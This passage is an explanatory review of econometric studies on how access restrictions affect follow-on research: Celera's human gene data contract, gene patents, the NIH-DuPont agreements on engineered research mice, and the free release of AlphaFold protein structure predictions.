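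Williams tests whether yearly publication counts from 1970 to 2000 predict which genes were Celera's. Across all genes they do, with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern this strong less than once in 1,000 times. The relationship is weaker among genes sequenced in 2001, but the p-value is still 0.033. Celera's genes were less promising on average, which partly explains the unadjusted gaps.

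Adjusting for earlier publications helps, but the result depends on the model. The table's adjustment assumes that each earlier paper adds a fixed number of later ones, and it removes more than 60 percent of the publication gap. Williams also fits a Poisson model, which assumes that each earlier paper multiplies the later count by a fixed factor. In that model, the adjustment reduces the shortfall only from 41 to 39 percent. The adjustment alone therefore can't show how much of the gap the contract caused. With a comparable model for yes-or-no outcomes, the adjusted gap in well-established links shrinks to half a percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

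The headline figure of 20 to 30 percent roughly summarizes the adjusted gaps, relative to the average gene. After controlling for earlier publications, the gaps range from 15 percent for publications to 35 percent for any known link.

### The same gene before and after

Williams follows each gene from 2001 to 2009 and compares its years under restriction with its later years, which removes lasting differences between genes. The regression has the same structure as the one for cell lines, with genes in place of papers. It estimates that a gene received 0.109 fewer publications a year while only Celera had sequenced it. Genes averaged 0.244 publications a year, so this is a shortfall of about 45 percent. The restriction also lowered the chance that a gene had any known link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points, or 22 percent of the average.

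In the event study, publications about a gene rose when it became public and stayed at about the higher level. This is evidence against the explanation that the restriction only delayed research for a year or two without preventing any. If researchers had waited for free data and then published everything at once, the backlog would have produced a temporary spike.

The event study is much less useful for checking parallel trends, because it has at most two years of data from before the genes became public, while Furman and Stern could plot nine. Celera's data came out in 2001, and most of its genes became public the next year, so they have only one restricted year. The 635 genes that stayed restricted until 2003 have two.

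The rise may also reflect a normal delay, since research on a gene may take a year or two to build up after its sequence is first published, even without restrictions. For the Celera genes, that period coincided with the end of the contract. Most control genes were at a different stage. Some had been public for years, and nearly 3,000 were not sequenced until 2008. Adjusting for each gene's fixed level of research does not correct for this difference in timing.

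### One more year of restriction

The most convincing comparison uses only Celera genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Celera had released all of them in the same draft, under the same contract, so research on the two groups should have built up similarly after that release. The groups differ in how long the restriction lasted. This comparison isn't possible for a resource that opens to everyone at once, such as the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

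Here the earlier publications don't reveal any selection. When Williams uses them to predict which genes had to wait until 2003, the p-value is 0.169, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in six. She infers that after 2001 the public project either wasn't trying to sequence the more valuable Celera genes first or wasn't succeeding. This test is less sensitive than the earlier ones because it covers only 1,682 genes, most with few or no earlier papers. Still, the order in which the public project worked gives little reason to expect a large difference between the genes it sequenced earlier and later.

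In 2001, the genes that would open in 2002 and the rest had similar numbers of publications. The newly opened genes had more in 2002, and publications on the rest rose similarly in 2003. After that, annual publications did not differ significantly between the groups. However, a larger share of the genes that opened in 2002 came to have a known link to a trait. This gap lasted through 2008, although it was statistically significant in only some of those years.

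These results are compatible because annual publications count only each year's new papers, while known links accumulate. Suppose researchers publish no papers on a restricted gene and two a year on an open one. If some genes open at the start of 2002 and the rest at the start of 2003, both groups get two papers per gene each year from 2003 onwards. But by the end of 2005, the genes that opened in 2002 have eight papers each and the others have six. To catch up, each of the later genes would need two extra papers, such as four in one year instead of two.

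Williams checks this by comparing the genes that opened in 2002 with those that opened in 2003, measuring the second group one year later. For instance, she compares the first group's links in 2005 with the second group's in 2006. She finds no significant difference in any year. This fits a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of restriction, though with so few genes it would also fit a somewhat smaller or larger loss. NBER suggests that research has increasing returns, meaning that each discovery about a gene makes the next one easier. That would tend to widen the early group's lead every year. Since annual publications converged, a simple lost year explains this comparison better.

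The stock measure is also narrow, because "any known link" is almost the same as "at least one paper". In the catalogue, no gene without a listed link had any publications, and fewer than 1 percent of the genes with a link had none. The lasting gap therefore shows that some genes that stayed restricted for longer still had no paper years later, but it doesn't show how much was known about the genes that had one.

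Another weakness is how the study dates the end of the restriction. Public laboratories posted their sequences in GenBank, an archive in which one gene can have hundreds of unconnected records. Williams therefore uses RefSeq, a curated database with one record per molecule, and treats a gene as public from the year it first appears there. But RefSeq also takes some sequences from published papers. If a new paper on a gene sometimes led the curators to add it, publications would rise in the year of entry even if access had no effect. Some of the rise did come in the year of entry, although research normally takes months to reach print. In spot checks, RefSeq dates followed GenBank dates after a short delay, which is reassuring, but she had no systematic way to compare them.

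This comparison measures the effect of an additional year of restriction on genes that had all been restricted already, so it can't measure the effect of the first year.

### How the contract could discourage permitted research

Williams suggests that academics may have avoided Celera genes, even though they could use the data freely and publish, because the permission was less clear than it looked. One scientist told Williams she hadn't known whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped to commercialise their findings, and could not be sure when academic work would count as commercial.

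For companies, the difficulty was bargaining with Celera over the earnings from a product. Suppose a diagnostic test would earn $10 million and cost $6 million to develop. Before spending anything, the developer can refuse any deal that leaves it with less than $6 million. Once it has spent the money, even a small share of the earnings is better than nothing, so Celera could demand half. The developer would then lose $1 million, and if it expects this, it will not develop the test.

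An early agreement would solve the problem, but companies usually don't make one. Williams cites a finding that only 23 percent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed in advance, and her conversations with researchers suggested that Celera usually negotiated afterwards. Negotiating early is also risky for the developer, which has to reveal its idea to a company that also makes genetic products. Celera could not avoid the problem by doing all the research itself, since its scientists would not have thought of every use for every gene.

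These explanations are plausible, but the study does not measure which of them mattered. It has no record of who asked for access or which negotiations failed.

### Displacement and Celera's reason to sequence

Researchers who avoided Celera genes may have studied other genes instead. Williams acknowledges this and cites surveys by Walsh and colleagues in which restricted access to research inputs seemed to change which projects scientists chose.

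Displacement would barely change the estimated effect per gene. If all 1,400 missing publications had moved to the other 26,200 genes, each of those genes would have gained only about 0.05 publications on average. The total number of publications would then have stayed the same, though research could still have suffered if researchers moved from better projects to worse ones.

The study compares research on Celera's restricted genes with what would have happened had the same genes been in the public domain from the start, so it doesn't measure Celera's overall effect on research. Without Celera, scientists would have had to wait for the public project to sequence those genes, in 2002 or 2003 at the earliest. The public project also moved its deadline forward after Celera entered, and many observers credit the competition. If they are right, research on thousands of other genes began sooner,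 and the prospect of selling restricted data may have made that possible.

Williams concludes that, since Celera was already sequencing the genome, another way of rewarding it might have been better. A government could have paid the company a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain. This would have allowed whatever research the contract prevented, and the payment could have preserved the reward for sequencing. A funder who required free release without paying for it might get more follow-on research from existing data, but fewer companies might be willing to produce the next set.

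### Patents on genes

A patent, by contrast, gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing a description of it. Scientists can therefore read a patented gene sequence, though they may need permission for some uses. For this reason, *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments* (Williams, 2017) treats the effect of disclosure on follow-on work separately from the effect of the exclusive right.

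Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had appeared more valuable than other genes before anyone patented them. Simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would therefore make patents appear to help research. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in the Celera study, where the public project had sequenced many of the promising genes first.

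Their first solution is to compare genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Someone thought each of these genes was worth the cost of an application, so the two groups should be more alike. *Encouraging innovation* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that both groups followed much the same path in publications and clinical trials, while genes that nobody had tried to patent received far less attention. Most of the apparent benefit of patents therefore came from which genes people chose to claim.

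The comparison assumes that patent decisions are unrelated to a gene's scientific promise. This assumption could fail if applicants were more persistent in revising and resubmitting applications for their best genes. The patented genes would then be more promising than the unpatented ones, which could hide some harm caused by the patents.

The second solution uses differences between patent examiners. All examiners are supposed to apply the same standards, including that an invention be new, useful and not obvious (Sampat and Williams 2018, appendix). In practice, some grant patents more readily than others. If the patent office assigns similar applications without regard to their promise, chance determines which applicants get lenient examiners.

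In an invented example, lenient examiners grant 80 percent of gene applications and strict ones grant 60 percent. Genes in the lenient group later average 1.98 publications, and those in the strict group average 2.00. The lenient group therefore has 0.20 more patents per application and 0.02 fewer publications per gene. Dividing 0.02 by 0.20 gives an estimated loss of 0.1 publications for each patent, or about 5 percent of the average.

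The division is valid only if examiners affect later research only by granting or refusing patents. A lenient examiner might also approve broader claims or decide sooner, and either could affect later research. The result also applies only to applications that some examiners would grant and others would refuse. Applications so strong that every examiner would grant them contribute nothing to the estimate, although the resulting patents may be the hardest for other researchers to avoid.

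Both approaches led Sampat and Williams to conclude that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation.

### Why a data contract might matter more than a patent

The most likely reason for the difference is that scientists had to accept Celera's contract before they could see the data. By contrast, an academic can read a patented sequence, run an experiment and publish without finding out that it is patented. Patent holders also have little to gain from suing a university laboratory that sells nothing. Companies face more risk from patents, but they can begin research and put off getting a licence until they have a product.

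The same distinction exists for AI models. A developer can offer a model only through its own interface, which lets it control what researchers can examine, or publish the weights with a ban on commercial use, which leaves most experiments possible. If the genetic evidence applies to AI models, interface-only access would discourage more research than the commercial ban, but neither gene study tests this.

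Comparing the two gene studies does not cleanly separate the effect of contracts from that of patents, because Celera was applying for patents while it sold its data. The patent office refused most of the applications, but researchers could not have known that in 2001, and some may have avoided Celera genes for fear of future patents. The estimated effect of the contract may include the effect of that fear. The studies also use different genes and comparison groups, and the Celera estimates may be too high for the reasons given above, so part of the difference between their results could come from the methods.

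An average effect near zero can also hide harm in particular cases. Sampat writes in *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* that the effects of patents depend on, among other things, the technology and whether the likely follow-on researchers are public or private. Diagnostic testing is an obvious place to look for harm, because a patent on a gene can give one company sole control over tests for it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, even once isolated. Isolated sequences can still qualify for patents in the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* (2024).

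## Removing licence restrictions on research mice

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont, unlike most patent holders, pursued universities over their use of patented methods of engineering mice. It stopped after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated free use for academics. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compare research on the mice covered by these agreements with research on mice that had been open all along. They conclude that openness brought in new researchers and more varied research, and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

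Their article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in February 2016. The estimates below come from the 1 May 2009 version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), unless the text names another source. The published article has the same number of mice as the 2009 version, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016). Aghion's November 2016 lecture slides, *Économie de la science*, still give the 2009 estimates.

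### Four kinds of mice and DuPont's terms

For most of the twentieth century, scientists who wanted a mouse with a particular disease relied on spontaneous mice, which carry natural mutations that breeders noticed and preserved. From the 1980s they could also alter chosen genes. Researchers delete a gene in a knock-out mouse to see what the gene does. An Onco mouse carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. In a Cre-lox mouse, a molecular cutting tool turns a gene off only in a particular tissue, such as the liver. Creating a new line of engineered mice took at least 18 months.

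Patents covered all three engineering methods. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, supplied the mice at roughly cost. DuPont had developed Cre-lox itself, and it held an exclusive licence to Harvard's Onco patents because it had given Harvard $6 million in 1981 for the research behind them. *Managing innovation* (Blaug, Chien and Shuster, 2004) explains that the Onco patents covered essentially any non-human mammal with an added cancer gene. Even a university that built its own cancer-prone mouse would probably infringe them.

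DuPont's licence required researchers to report on their experiments every year and restricted their sharing of mice with colleagues. It also gave the company a reach-through right, which entitled it to revenue from any commercial product that came out of the work. Few universities signed. Scientists could still get mice informally, against their universities' rules and at the risk of a lawsuit, but the makers of Cre-lox mice often wanted co-authorship in return. Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne created the first mouse with a gene that researchers could switch in a chosen cell type. Jaffe reports in *The Scientist* that it spread more slowly than Rajewsky had expected.

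Onco mice were easier to obtain. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory announced that it would supply them without a licence, openly defying DuPont. Blaug and colleagues add that DuPont's early Onco licences were cheap and had few restrictions, and that the harsh terms came in the mid-1990s. If so, access was fairly good in some of the years before the Onco agreement.

### What the agreements changed

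The Cre-lox agreement took effect on 1 July 1998, and the Onco agreement followed a year later. Researchers who had needed a costly licence now filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association. Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that DuPont made a separate agreement allowing the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

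NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) left some restrictions in place. A university that received a Cre-lox mouse still needed DuPont's written permission to pass it on to anyone else, so a central supplier remained important. The agreement also excluded work for the direct benefit of a company.

DuPont interpreted that last exclusion broadly for Onco mice, arguing that company-sponsored university research fell outside the free terms and required further licences. The University of California refused to take them, and NIH sided with the university in October 2003, but Blaug and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved in June 2004. The Associated Press' *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice* reported in November 2003 that many researchers still complained about the terms, which DuPont and Harvard called typical. Murray and colleagues count citations up to 2006, so the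 restrictions were only partly lifted for much of their "after" period.

### Comparing mice under different patents

Researchers who use a new mouse usually cite the paper that first described it. Murray and colleagues took 2,171 such papers, published between 1987 and 1998, from a public database of research mice.

| | Cre-lox | Onco | Knock-out | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 28 | 102 | 1,895 | 146 |
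| Average year of publication | 1996.7 | 1993.4 | 1995.8 | 1993.5 |
| Average citations a year | 14.7 | 12.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| Open supply before the agreements | No | Yes, without a licence | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement | July 1998 | July 1999 | None | None |

The regression is similar to the one for the tumour cell lines. Its window covers the year of the agreement and the following year, so the "after" period starts in 2000 for Cre-lox and 2001 for Onco.

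After the agreements, citations to the affected papers were 30 percent higher than if they had followed the controls. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 47 percent. The gain was 22 percent in the first three years after the window and 43 percent later. Murray and colleagues interpret this growth as a sign of new lines of research leading to others, rather than of a single burst of postponed projects.

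The separate estimates are 47 percent for Cre-lox and 27 percent for Onco. The Cre-lox figure depends on very little earlier data. The average Cre-lox paper came out in late 1996, so it had little more than a year of citations before the window opened in 1998, all from the early period when citations were still rising. If citations to papers on a new and difficult technique rise more slowly at first and keep rising for longer, the model would attribute the later part of that rise to the agreement.

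### Whether knock-out mice are good controls

Knock-out mice are attractive controls because they are also engineered, serve similar research and were covered by a patent that its owner could have enforced. Murray and colleagues say there is no evidence that potential demand for Cre-lox or Onco mice was growing faster or slower than demand for knock-outs. But Cre-lox was more precise than knock-outs because it let researchers disable a gene in one organ and leave it working in the others. Scientists might have moved towards it in the early 2000s whatever the licence terms.

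Companies offer a partial check, because the agreements gave them no free access. A companion paper, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010), plots patents that mention each technology and finds that companies' Cre-lox patenting did not respond to the agreement. That counts against a sudden general surge of interest in 1998. However, Cre-lox patents peaked at more than 450 a year, while knock-out patents ranged from about 50 to 250, so interest in the two technologies evidently did not change in the same way everywhere.

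To check whether the affected papers were already diverging before the agreements, Murray and colleagues estimate a separate trend for them. They find a difference of only 0.3 percent a year before the agreements, and an additional 5 percent a year afterwards. This change in trend is statistically significant, which supports their interpretation. But the confidence interval for the earlier trend extends to about 3 percent a year, which would compound to 27 percent over eight years, roughly the time from the middle of the "before" period to the middle of the "after" period. Year-by-year estimates show no significant rise before the agreements, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these are imprecise.

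Some laboratories may also have switched from knock-out mice to newly available Cre-lox mice. This would hardly distort the comparison, because the extra citations were only about 500 a year, or 1 percent of the knock-out papers' citations. It matters more for the total, since all 500 could be citations that would otherwise have gone to knock-out papers.

### Surprise after years of lobbying

Scientists had campaigned against DuPont's terms for most of the decade. Some tried to have the patents declared invalid, and others shared mice against their universities' advice. The agreements were therefore not accidental, unlike a curator's change of job. Murray and colleagues argue that their timing and scope were still a surprise, because the two sides could have settled at any point from the early 1990s. NIH also negotiated over whole technologies, rather than picking out individual mice in which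 interest was rising.

The argument addresses the concern that particular mice were selected better than the concern that the technologies were. If scientists complained most when Cre-lox was becoming indispensable, NIH would have acted just as demand was starting to rise quickly. There were also only two agreements. Anything else that affected Cre-lox or cancer mice around 2000 would affect all the papers in that group together, and the standard errors don't account for this because they treat each paper as independent.

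The Onco agreement was also easier to foresee. Blaug and colleagues mention four years of negotiation, and in August 1998 the parties to the Cre-lox agreement were already calling their deal a model for others. A laboratory that expected free Onco mice might have postponed its project.

Onco citations rose just before researchers could benefit from the agreement, whereas postponement would have lowered them. Although the agreement took effect in July 1999, NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) bears an NIH signature dated 18 January 2000. *Nature* reported the news nine days later in Smaglik (2000), *NIH cancer researchers to get free access to 'OncoMouse'*. Few experiments prompted by the agreement could have been published by the end of 2000. Yet Onco citations were already 19 percent higher in 1999 and 2000, and the later gain of 27 percent is only about 7 percent above that level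 (1.267 divided by 1.188). Cre-lox citations rose by a statistically insignificant 7 percent in the window, as a delay between access and publication would predict.

One explanation is that scientists who had used Onco mice without a licence now felt safe to publish, so some of the increase was research they had already done. Another is that interest in Onco mice was already growing. Either way, the timing of the Cre-lox estimate is more convincing, though the estimate is based on 28 papers.

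### Why openness could change what people study

The usual economic case for patents on research tools is that they give firms an incentive to do the early work. In an invented example, a product worth $100 million needs two stages of research, each of which costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. Once the first stage has succeeded, the second is worth $40 million (half of 100, minus 10). The expected profit from the first stage is therefore $10 million (half of 40, minus 10). If open access lets a different firm do the second stage and keep $20 million of the $40 million, the expected profit from the first stage falls to zero, and nobody has a financial reason to begin.

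Murray and colleagues accept this effect but add two others. First, an early result is worth nothing if nobody develops it, and openness makes it more likely that a suitable person will come across it. Second, a company directs its scientists to the project most likely to be profitable, while academics choose for themselves and often choose something else. Suppose 60 percent of academics would pursue a tool's obvious use. The other 40 percent contribute nothing to research on the tool if it is closed, but if it is open, some of them will try it on a problem of their own, a use the owner would never have thought to license.

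High access fees and paperwork discourage such attempts more than they discourage established work. A laboratory with a productive line of research can justify them, but one with a speculative idea from another field usually can't. The theory therefore predicts that easier access will bring more newcomers and a wider range of subjects, as well as more papers.

### Measuring who entered and what they studied

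To test this, Murray and colleagues divided the citations to each mouse paper into new and old. They counted a citation as coming from a new author if the citing paper's last author had not been the last author of any paper citing that mouse paper in an earlier year. In biology, the last author is normally the senior scientist. They applied the same rule to institutions, journals and subject keywords. The citation database assigns the keywords, so authors cannot choose fashionable ones.

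| Change after the agreements | New to the mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

The gain in new keywords grew from 18 percent in the first three years to 41 percent later. By then, citations from earlier users had also risen significantly, by 22 percent, while those from new senior authors had risen by 54 percent. Some newcomers had presumably become regular users.

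These measures count what is new among the papers citing a particular mouse. "Diabetes" counts as a new keyword the first time a diabetes paper cites a particular cancer mouse, even if hundreds of other mice are already used in diabetes research. A former assistant who starts her own laboratory and keeps using the same mouse counts as a new senior author. Her institution counts as new only if she has moved to one that had never cited the mouse.

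A larger problem with the contrast between the columns is that the 2009 model gives each mouse paper a single level of citations for new and old authors alike, so it doesn't allow for papers that always had an unusual mix. Suppose control papers get 6 citations a year from new authors and 4 from old ones, while a Cre-lox paper gets 8 and 2, both before and after the agreement. The model fits the Cre-lox paper's total of 10 citations a year but applies the control papers' mix of 6 and 4. Only the terms for the years after the agreement can absorb the difference, so the model estimates a gain of 33 percent among new authors and a loss of 50 percent among old ones, although neither rate changed.

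The affected papers may well have had such a mix, because they had fewer citations than the knock-out papers and so fewer past users who could return to them. When Murray and colleagues allow separate trends for the affected papers, the immediate gain is 12 percent for new authors and 3 percent for old ones, but the difference is not significant.

A graph in the American Economic Association's summary avoids this problem because it follows the same papers over time. Among mouse papers published from 1992 to 1994, those on knock-out mice attracted fewer new keywords every year, as subjects ran out. The Cre-lox and Onco papers attracted more after the agreements. Few Cre-lox papers are that old, so the increase probably comes mainly from the Onco papers. The graph makes the finding on diversity more credible than the regression alone does, but it plots averages, so it does not show how much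 a few popular mice contributed.

### Permission and delivery

The Cre-lox agreement changed both the mice's supplier and their legal position, whereas moving the tumour cell lines changed only the supplier. Before the agreement, a laboratory needed DuPont's permission and a colleague willing to ship the mouse. Afterwards, it could order the mouse from the Jackson Laboratory with a standard form. The 47 percent gain therefore does not separate the effect of the licence change from the effect of having a dependable supplier with healthy, correctly identified animals.

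The Onco agreement comes closer to changing only permission, because the Jackson Laboratory was already distributing those mice. An AI developer makes a similar change when it relaxes the licence on a model people can already download. The 20-point difference between the Cre-lox gain of 47 percent and the Onco gain of 27 percent is not good evidence of the effect of delivery. It is well within the statistical noise, and the two groups also differ in their research subjects, the age of their papers and DuPont's behaviour after the agreements.

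Murray and colleagues compare citations in basic and applied journals to try to separate two effects. They expected better physical access to help basic research, and the removal of DuPont's claims on later products to help applied research. For Cre-lox mice, citations rose by 121 percent in basic journals and did not change significantly in applied ones. For Onco mice, citations rose by 57 percent in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones.

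The pattern matches the prediction closely, but the regression again gives each paper a single level for both types of journal. Cancer mice naturally appear more often in clinical journals, and a tool for studying what genes do in particular tissues appears more often in basic ones. Such a permanent difference would produce the same pattern without any agreement. The Onco agreement also fits the explanation poorly, because it still prohibited testing compounds for a company's benefit, and DuPont kept demanding licences for sponsored research. Any extra applied work would therefore have had to be mostly non-commercial.

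### New mice after the agreements

If openness reduces what people earn from making research tools, they may make fewer of them. The 2009 version set aside the question of how to reward the original discovery. The published article addresses part of that question and finds that greater openness "does not reduce the creation of new genetically engineered mice". The American Economic Association's summary reports that the agreements did not seem to inhibit the creation of new Cre-lox or Onco mice.

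This result is less surprising given that most makers of the mice were academics, who were DuPont's customers. Their reward for making a mouse was usually a publication and the citations that followed, so the agreements took away little that they had been earning. The agreements also made it cheaper for them to use the company's methods. *Patents and the Challenge of 'Open Source' in an Emergent Biological Commons* examines the related question of why scientists who deposited engineered mice at the Jackson Laboratory did not assert patent rights in the way advocates of patents had expected.

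The agreements might even have been expected to increase the number of new mice, but the Cre-lox agreement did not allow free use of the technology to build libraries of altered mouse stem cells, from which laboratories could have produced many new lines. A finding of no reduction is therefore compatible with a modest increase limited by this restriction, as well as with a decline too small to detect among so few mice.

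Patents are mainly supposed to protect a different incentive, a company's willingness to invest in the next method of engineering mice. DuPont had already developed Cre-lox when it signed, and it kept the right to charge commercial users. One of its vice presidents told Russo that the deal gave academics the invention for free "while retaining commercial rights that are reasonable". Another company might still expect NIH to press it to give up its academic revenue from an equally useful tool. To detect that response, researchers would have to track investment in new engineering methods rather than count new mice, and this episode included only three important methods.

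## A free release to everyone at once: predicted protein structures

DuPont's agreements opened access to two kinds of research mice and left access to others unchanged, so Murray and colleagues could use the others as a control group. In July 2021 Google DeepMind, an AI company, posted hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures online, free for anyone to use from that day. Because every researcher gained access at once, there was no obvious control group, and a before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic on laboratories. The release of a language model such as Meta's LLaMA raises the same problem.

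An exposure design gets around this by comparing units that the same release to everyone affects to different degrees. For example, a free map of a whole country adds little in districts that surveyors have already covered and a lot in districts they never reached. If mining then increases in the unsurveyed districts relative to the surveyed ones, the map is a likely reason, provided that mining would otherwise have changed similarly in both.

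In their April 2026 working paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein applied this design to the protein predictions. They estimate that basic research on proteins without an earlier experimental structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one.

### What the predictions added

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a shape that affects what it does in the cell and which drugs can bind to it. The order of the amino acids is cheap to read from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s scientists have deposited about 130,000 distinct structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, but these cover fewer than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

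DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids and patterns in related proteins. In a blind contest in November 2020, it scored nearly 90, and the judges had long treated 90 as equal to an experimental result. The first AlphaFold had won in 2018 with nearly 60. Observers described shock at the 2020 result, so few laboratories can have planned for it before that November.

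The first release contained the program's code and 365,000 predictions, which covered almost all human proteins. DeepMind added 560,000 predictions in December 2021 and extended the database to more than 200 million in July 2022. It is hard to compare these stages the way Williams compared genes that opened in 2002 and in 2003, because the code was public from the start and a laboratory could predict a missing structure itself. Hill and Stein also date papers only by year.

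### Proteins with and without an earlier structure

Researchers learned little new from a protein's predicted structure if an experiment had already determined that structure. Hill and Stein use these "solved" proteins as the control group and the unsolved ones as the treated group. They follow 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, all from SwissProt, a catalogue that trained biologists maintain by hand.

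| | Solved before July 2021 | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 43,855 | 502,791 |
| Papers per protein, 2017–2020 | 4.83 | 0.55 |
| Share with any paper, 2017–2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Average confidence of the prediction (out of 100) | 87.8 | 87.5 |

SwissProt's curators read the literature and link each protein to papers that add substantial evidence about it. Hill and Stein count these papers, leaving out those about structure, to see whether the predictions helped other research. One such paper came from the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Based on that structure, the team proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and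 ran further experiments to confirm it.

The groups were very unequal before the release because scientists had spent fifty years solving the structures of the proteins they cared about most. Hill and Stein therefore use a Poisson model, which assumes that research on both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AlphaFold.

Subtraction would give nonsense here. Papers per solved protein fell by 39 percent after 2021, from roughly 1.2 a year to 0.7. Unsolved proteins had only about 0.14 papers a year to begin with, so the same absolute drop would have left them with fewer than zero.

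The similar confidence scores in the table also matter, because if AlphaFold had predicted unsolved proteins badly, the treated group would have received much less information than the design assumes.

### Where the range of 15 to 40 percent comes from

Part of the range comes from how to count a paper about several proteins. Curators linked Pauli's paper to eight, and 43 percent of the papers in the data concern more than one. Hill and Stein count them in three ways:

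| Method of counting | Relative rise, average for 2022–2024 |
|---|---|
| A full paper for every linked protein | 16% |
| An equal fraction for every linked protein | 22% |
| Only papers linked to a single protein | 25% |

The rest of the range comes from timing. These figures average over three years in which the effect was growing, and "up to 40 percent" describes only the last of them, 2024, when the effect had reached 35 to 40 percent. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the working paper, reports the average and the 2024 figure separately, giving 16 to 25 percent after the release and more than 35 percent by 2024.

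The event-study plots show this growth for all three ways of counting. Relative to 2020, the estimates for 2017 to 2019 are close to zero, so research on the two groups had been changing at similar rates, although three years is a short record for judging this. The estimates rise gradually after the release, which makes sense if researchers first had to look at a prediction, form a hypothesis, run experiments and publish.

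### Other explanations for the rise

The most troubling result is that recorded papers fell in both groups, by 39 percent per solved protein and by 29 percent per unsolved protein. The 16 percent "rise" for unsolved proteins is only relative to solved ones (0.71 divided by 0.61 is 1.16). Protein research did not necessarily shrink by a third, because SwissProt's curators take time to process new papers and many from the last few years may still be missing. Hill and Stein stop in 2024 because of this delay.

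A backlog doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups in the same proportion. But curators reject papers that repeat what is known, and this probably happens more often with famous proteins than with obscure ones. They might also reach papers on obscure proteins sooner. Either could produce a relative rise in catalogued papers on obscure proteins in the most recent years without any extra research. The flat line before 2021 is only weak evidence against this, because the curators had had years to work through papers from that period by the time Hill and Stein downloaded the data. Older copies of the catalogue would show whether its latest years had always seemed to favour unsolved proteins. If they had, part of the estimated effect would be an artefact.

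Hill and Stein also test whether some unrelated technology drew attention to unsolved proteins around 2021. The hosts of the database ask users to cite three AlphaFold papers. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited at least one of them about 50 percent more often than papers on solved proteins did. This fits their explanation, and a curation backlog would not obviously produce it.

But citations account for only a small part of the effect. About 2 percent of all the protein papers cited AlphaFold in 2024. If the true effect that year was 35 percent, about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins were extra (35 divided by 135), roughly ten times the share that cited AlphaFold. Many researchers may look up a prediction without citing it, as Hill and Stein suggest, but other causes could also explain part of the gap.

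The results by subject are also mixed. Papers on what proteins do, about half the total, rose by 16 percent, while by 2024 papers on gene expression, disease, protein sequences and interactions between proteins had risen by 60 to 100 percent. Predicted shapes have an obvious use in studying interactions, but it is less clear why they would prompt so much more work on sequences, since researchers need a protein's sequence before AlphaFold can predict its shape.

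About 40 percent of the proteins in SwissProt had a close relative with an experimental structure, which already gave some idea of their shape. In another test, Hill and Stein count proteins with such relatives as solved and move them into the control group. If the relative's structure had been as good as the protein's own, this should have raised the estimates. Under the broadest definition of solved, the estimates fell instead, to between 7 and 17 percent, which suggests that these proteins also gained from the predictions.

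DeepMind left out proteins shorter than about 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compare a small group of unsolved proteins just below that cutoff with somewhat longer ones. Research on the longer ones rose, but the confidence interval for 2024 runs from a twofold to a 200-fold increase. The comparison supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

### Laboratories kept solving structures

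The number of experimental structures deposited each quarter hardly changed through early 2024, although free predictions might have been expected to replace some of structural biologists' work. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate, and near the end of the period more than 60 percent of new deposits used data collected after the release. Scientists also did not move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly.

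This part of the study counts deposits over time, with no control group. Deposits might have risen without AlphaFold, in which case a flat line would conceal some substitution, or they might have fallen. Hill and Stein also point out that specialists may keep doing the work they trained for even after it becomes less useful.

They have better evidence that the predictions changed how experiments are done. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists must work out a protein's shape from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before the release, scientists used this shortcut for just under half of the structures without any similar predecessor, and afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. The rise was only five to seven points for proteins that already had close relatives, where scientists usually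 used the shortcut anyway. By early 2024, among structures that lacked a good experimental template and were solved using the shortcut with a named starting model, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

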